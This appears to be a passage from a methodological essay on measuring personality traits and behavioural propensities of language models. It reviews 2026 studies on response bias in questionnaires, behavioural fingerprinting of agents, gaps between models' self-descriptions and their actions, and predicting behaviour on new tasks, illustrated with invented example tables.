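Publishing scores with intervals avoids these problems, though readers may still look only at the averages. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics tool for AI evaluations, says that people might ignore even well-calibrated uncertainty when making decisions, and notes that it didn't include a user study. If a summary label is unavoidable, a researcher could assign it only when the whole interval lies on one side of the cut-off.

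### A minimal report

The table below uses the invented example to show the information a reader needs for one axis. The last three rows assume that the researcher tested 20 models and put the two domain scores on a common scale before adding them into a total.

| Following instructions without objection | Mechanical tasks | Judgment tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items × runs per item | 40 × 5 | 40 × 5 |
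| Unusable runs | 0 | 0 |
| Scorer | Program | Two judge models, checked against human ratings |
| Score (95% interval) | 0.95 (0.91–0.99) | 0.45 (0.34–0.56) |
| Standard deviation between items | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| How often two runs of an item agree | 93% | 69% |
| Score on 40 held-out items | 0.94 (0.90–0.98) | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
| Average of the 20 models | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| PRMSE of domain score/total | 0.80/0.58 | 0.80/0.58 |
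| Estimate after shrinkage | 0.94 | 0.48 |

A note under the table should list the model version, system prompt, sampling settings and test dates. If the researcher tested only a few models, it is better to leave out the last two rows than to fill them with unreliable estimates.

Even two cells can be informative, as Mikaelson and colleagues showed by varying who benefited from a gamble. Kimi K3 valued the same gamble at 9.6 tokens (interval 9.4 to 9.8) when it gambled for itself and at 7.8 tokens (7.4 to 8.2) when it gambled for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol's value was 9.5 tokens in both cases. Mikaelson and colleagues also mark the comparisons they withheld because a model's answers were unusable, so readers can tell a missing result from a finding of no difference.

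## Do repeatable scores measure the trait and predict behaviour elsewhere?

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found that five of the 56 models they tested at temperature zero gave the same answer to every statement in a personality questionnaire. Suppose one of them always answers 4 on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Its anxiety score would be 4 if the questionnaire had only statements about worrying, but 2 if it had only statements about staying calm, because agreeing with those lowers the score. The model would get the same score each time it took either questionnaire, but neither score would measure anxiety.

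### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

A *response bias* is a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, regardless of what the item is about. Meyer and colleagues separated it from the trait by comparing forward items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, with reverse items, where agreement indicates less. On a five-point scale,

average answer to forward items = trait + bias

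average answer to reverse items = 6 − trait + bias

Solving these equations for the model that always answers 4 gives a trait of 3, the exact midpoint, and a bias of +1.

Across models, average scores on forward and reverse items correlate negatively if the models differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. Under this statistical model, the share of variance due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 language models, so bias accounts for 9% of the variance between people and 84% of the variance between models. Across all five traits in the questionnaire, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Leaving out the five models with constant answers lowers the range for models only to about 78–87%.

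These percentages describe raw answers, and ordinary scoring removes much of the bias if the questionnaire is balanced. Scoring flips the answers to reverse items before averaging, so if a proportion p of the items are reverse items,

score = trait + (1 − 2p) × bias

The neuroticism scale has 27 reverse items out of 60, which leaves only a tenth of the bias in the score, while a scale with no reverse items leaves all of it.

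Unbalanced scales also look the most reliable. In 29 scales and behavioural tasks, Meyer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between the proportion of reverse items and how closely the items agreed with one another across models. In people the correlation was −0.41. On scales with few or no reverse items, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between items, reached 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a good scale. On balanced scales, agreement between items was close to zero. Balancing a scale keeps bias out of the score, but in these models the balanced scores measured very little of the trait.

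Behavioural tasks had the same problem. A model that prefers whichever lottery is labelled B looks like a risk-taker if B is always the riskier one. *Your LLM, Your Style* has this problem because it presents the options in a fixed order.

Repeated runs wouldn't expose the bias, because each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size, at least within the same type of test. Among the open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only weakly with size, and the trend wasn't statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models averaged about half the bias of the open ones, but more than twice that of the average person.

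The study covers only personality and attitudes to risk, and the models answered by choosing a number or a labelled option. It is weaker evidence about behaviour in free text, such as withdrawing a correct answer when a user objects, because the model has no numbers or labels to favour. A researcher can still include cases in which the trait and a habit would produce different behaviour. If a model gives way to wrong objections, the researcher should check whether it also changes its answer when the user agrees with it.

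### Favourable self-descriptions and prompt layout

Reverse-scored items can't detect a tendency to describe oneself favourably. A model trained to sound well adjusted will disagree with items about worrying and agree with items about staying calm, as a calm respondent would.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or more, so their scores mostly measured one thing. The researchers also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that alignment training moved scores towards socially desirable traits. Differences in how favourably models describe themselves might therefore explain these correlations, although response bias could contribute too.

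Differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores. If the other 97% were independent noise, averaging about 130 observations would still give a reliability of 0.80, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. But the researcher would be reliably measuring a very small difference, and nearly the same difference on four of the five axes.

The layout of a prompt can also matter more than the personality it describes. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) had 13 open models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters answer questionnaires as five different personas. They used five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the statement and the answer symbols (for example 1–5, I–V or A–E), which gave 625 ways of asking one persona about one statement.

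On the Big Five questionnaire, the answer distributions from two of these equivalent prompts differed on average by 0.5 to 1.05 points on the five-point scale, depending on the model. A difference of 0.5 could mean that half the probability moved by one point. In most models, changing the instruction or the answer symbols had a larger effect than paraphrasing the persona or the statement. For many statements, the four superficial changes together explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did.

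The experiment probably overstates the problem for current large models, since personas had more influence in the larger models tested. The personas also came from a general-purpose dataset and may not have differed much on the measured traits. Because the models were playing roles, the results don't show how much layout affects a model's default behaviour.

### Recognizing a model doesn't show what its traits are

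Questionnaires are a poor guide to models' traits, but models have stable and distinctive habits. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires five times each in both Chinese and English. Classifiers trained on some of the runs identified which model had produced the others with an accuracy of about 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.11 for guessing. Classifiers trained in one language and tested in the other reached at most 0.78.

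The classifiers did almost as well when they saw only which items each model had left unanswered, identifying models with an accuracy of about 0.67 to 0.78. Some items remained unanswered after five attempts because the model refused, called the question inapplicable to an AI or gave an unusable reply. The share of such items ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek V3.2. The pattern of unanswered items isn't a score on any trait in the questionnaires, so a classifier can recognize a model without measuring its traits. Shao and colleagues call the validity of these questionnaires for language models provisional and say that researchers still need to compare the results with behaviour on other tasks.

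In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour instead of using questionnaires. They compared how eight models carried out everyday tasks, such as helping a parent limit a child's tablet use, and derived 23 axes from the differences. One axis is whether the agent asks the user questions before its first answer, after it, both or never. Others cover when it searches the web and whether it states its assumptions.

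They then collected 408 trajectories on 17 new tasks and had judge models label each one on every axis. For each pair of models, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart using 16 of the tasks, then tested it on the remaining one. It picked the right model 92.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy was 72.8% with labels based on a standard list of human values and 87.2% with labels based on an existing list of agent actions.

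Song and colleagues tested whether whole profiles carry over to different tasks in a larger experiment with 18 models and 86 tasks. They built one profile of each model from half of the tasks and another from the other half. The closest match to a profile was the same model's other profile in 89.9% of cases, and it always came from the same model family. With only 10% of the tasks, the match was correct 80.2% of the time.

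This is strong evidence that models have recognizable habits that persist across tasks, but not that the axes are named correctly. If Song and colleagues had called question-asking "humility" and the use of decorative symbols "warmth", the classifier would still have reached 92.2% accuracy on the same data. A judge that consistently misread one model's style could even raise the accuracy.

The names in *AGENTHABIT* are fairly safe because they stay close to what the judge looked for. Saying that an agent asks questions before answering takes little interpretation, but calling it considerate would require evidence that it also takes account of users' needs in other ways. The judge still has to apply the labels correctly. In a check on 17 trajectories, the judge that Song and colleagues chose for the larger experiment agreed with the majority of human annotators 83.5% of the time.

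### Comparing trait scores with self-descriptions and human choices

If a trait has the right name, its score should agree with other measures of the same trait. Zhao and colleagues compared their six factors of agent behaviour with the models' self-reported Big Five scores. A typical correlation was 0.07, between "energetic" and extraversion. Planfulness correlated with conscientiousness at 0.12. "Responsible", which measures cooperative language, correlated with agreeableness at −0.20, the opposite of what its name suggests. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at about 0.30.

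The gap between models and people is less certain than it looks. The extraversion result's p-value of 0.58 implies a sample of roughly 65 models, so a true correlation of 0.3 is near the edge of the range consistent with the data. The pairs of concepts also match only loosely.

Song and colleagues avoided the loose matching by asking 14 models about the same 23 behaviours they had observed. For example, they asked how the assistant responds when it can't satisfy all of a user's constraints. The models' answers matched their most common behaviour in 50.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random answers. The self-descriptions were therefore more accurate than chance, but they were still wrong about half the time, even though the questions described the behaviour directly.

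In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared the actions models recommended with people's choices and with the models' self-descriptions. The team, mostly from Google Research, turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice. Each situation has two possible actions, one of which shows more of a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. Ten people chose the better action in each situation. The researchers collected 20 free-text replies from each of 25 models at temperature 1.0 and used a judge model to identify which action each reply recommended.

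All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This suggests a mismatch, but the midpoint of a rating scale needn't correspond to recommending the impulsive action in half of a particular set of situations. The models' self-ratings also often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice than others, which is more informative.

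Even when people were evenly split, a model usually recommended the same action in more than 90% of its 20 replies. So models can be very consistent on judgment tasks, at least when the prompt tells them to commit to one action, as it did here. The researchers also took one reply from each of ten models from different families, and on average at least 83% of those replies agreed, even where people disagreed most.

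A model can consistently recommend an action that most people would reject. When 80–90% of the annotators agreed on an action, even some frontier models favoured the other action in 15–20% of cases. In one situation, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten annotators would wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. If it gave that advice in all 20 runs, its impulsiveness score for this situation would have no run-to-run variance. The human choices would show that the model is more impulsive here than people think wise, but they wouldn't make the score any more or less accurate.

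### Does a trait predict success?

A trait score is also better supported if it predicts an outcome that the trait should affect. Zhao and colleagues found that models with higher planfulness scores tended to succeed at more tasks, with a correlation of 0.38. This is roughly what we would expect if the score measures planfulness, but there are other explanations.

Newer models tend to be more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and more capable. If success had a hypothetical correlation of 0.5 with release date, the correlation between planfulness and success among models of the same age would be only about 0.22. The success rates and planfulness scores also come from the same trajectories, so an agent might state more plans because a task is going well. On the other hand, Zhao and colleagues balanced successful and failed runs where they could when selecting trajectories, which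 probably made models' success rates more alike and weakened the correlation.

A trait can matter for success without any correlation at all. The "deliberate" factor had a correlation of only 0.06 with success, but too little analysis and too much could both be harmful. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a formula for such cases. Each task has a band of suitable trait levels, from l to u, and a model with trait level θ succeeds with probability

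P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a sets how sharply the probability falls at the edges of the band, and A makes it equal to 1 in the middle. For example, suppose a model that likes red has to choose the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly.

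### Predicting behaviour on new tasks

Profiles of ability can predict results on unfamiliar tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) uses 18 scales to describe what a task demands. The scales include attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). A language model rates each task from 0 to 5 on every scale. A tested model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A separate program uses the demand ratings to predict success on new tasks.

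Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will succeed on a task. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because if a model succeeds on 80% of tasks, always predicting success is right 80% of the time. Microsoft says the method outperformed traditional ones. The ratings also showed that some tests don't measure only what they are supposed to. For example, a benchmark based on a civil service exam was supposed to measure logical reasoning but also required specialized knowledge.

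The same approach is harder to apply to traits than to abilities. Ability tests have correct answers, and more ability rarely makes a model fail them. A trait researcher would have to rate how strongly each new situation encourages the behaviour, then predict how often the model will show it. For example, they might rate how convincing a user's objection is and predict how often the model will give way.

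Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had a language model rate questions from six existing benchmarks on the 18 ability scales and on three propensities: risk aversion, extraversion and answering when unsure. They trained classifiers to predict whether each of 12 models would answer a question correctly. On benchmarks the classifiers hadn't seen, adding the propensity ratings improved prediction for 10 of the 12 models and raised the average AUC (where guessing scores 0.5) by 0.019. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance.

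Even the larger gain is small. The propensity ratings also described the questions rather than the models, so the experiment shows that knowing what a question demands helps with prediction, but it doesn't test whether a model's measured trait predicts its behaviour. The classifiers predicted correct answers rather than how often a model would show a behaviour such as giving way.

### A decisive test of a domain profile

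Researchers could test this more directly by measuring a model's traits on one set of tasks and using the scores to predict its behaviour on another. They would compare predictions from a single run, from the model's overall mean and from its mean in the relevant domain. In the invented example used earlier to build a domain profile, the model followed instructions without objecting in 95% of runs on mechanical tasks and 45% on judgment tasks. On held-out items, its rates were 94% and 49%. The averages for 20 models were 90% and 60%.

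| Basis for the prediction | Error on mechanical tasks | Error on judgment tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run in the same domain | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| The model's overall mean (0.70) | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| The average of 20 models in the domain | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| That average, lowered by 0.05 because this model's overall mean is 0.05 below average | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| The model's own domain mean | 0.01 | 0.04 |

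(The errors for one run are typical values, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.)

The domain mean gives the best predictions, but the overall mean does badly partly because it doesn't account for the models' shared tendency to object more on judgment tasks. Adjusting for this reduces its error on those tasks from 0.21 to 0.06, close to the domain mean's 0.04. The held-out rate has a standard error of more than 0.05, so we can't tell from one model which of these two predictions is better. A real study would need to average the squared errors over many models.

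The held-out behaviour also has to be measured differently from the original score. Otherwise, a response bias could make the prediction succeed. The model that always answers 4 on statements about worrying will also answer 4 on new ones, and a judge that scores one model's politeness as deference will probably do the same on held-out replies. A stronger test would use a score for giving way in scripted conversations to predict how often an agent abandons a correct fix during a real code review, with people checking the outcome.

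Nobody seems to have published this comparison of single runs, overall means and domain means. Song and colleagues came closest for behaviour. They matched profiles from separate halves of their tasks, but reported how often the right model matched rather than how far predicted rates were from observed ones. Their data cover 18 models with three runs of each task, which would allow at least the simpler version of the test. The 86 tasks are spread over 17 domains, and with only about five tasks per domain, researchers would probably have to merge domains to get usable means.

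### New versions and new harnesses

A successful prediction would apply only to the model version that the researcher tested. In Zhao and colleagues' data, release date correlated at −0.68 with "responsible" and −0.53 with "energetic", so a newer model may communicate quite differently from an older one. Models in the same family can also differ. Song and colleagues measured the similarity of profiles on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average for all pairs of models was 0.80. The three Claude models they tested averaged slightly less, at 0.77, whereas the three GPT-5.6 models averaged 0.93.

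The effects of updates to a deployed model can also be hard to separate from those of other changes. Shao and colleagues tested one version of their prompt in April 2026 and another in June, and acknowledge that the differences could reflect updates to the models as well as the new wording. Rerunning some of the original prompts in June would have helped to separate the two effects.

The effect of a new harness probably depends on the axis. Song and colleagues used one system prompt and one set of tools for every agent, so their matching results don't show whether profiles stay the same when the harness changes. But they also instructed Gemma 4 31B to adopt the behaviour it showed least often on each axis. The share of runs with heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, while the share with sources cited throughout the answer rose only from 4.1% to 6.6%. A score for decorative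 symbols could therefore stop predicting behaviour once a developer adds one line to the system prompt, whereas a score for citing sources is more likely to remain accurate.

The smaller Gemma 4 12B responded similarly, and the changes in the two models had a correlation of 0.91 across axes. A researcher might therefore be able to use a small model to find which scores are sensitive to prompts, then retest only those axes when a larger model from the same family moves to a new harness. But two models from one family are weak evidence that this would work, and new tools could change behaviour in ways that a new instruction doesn't.
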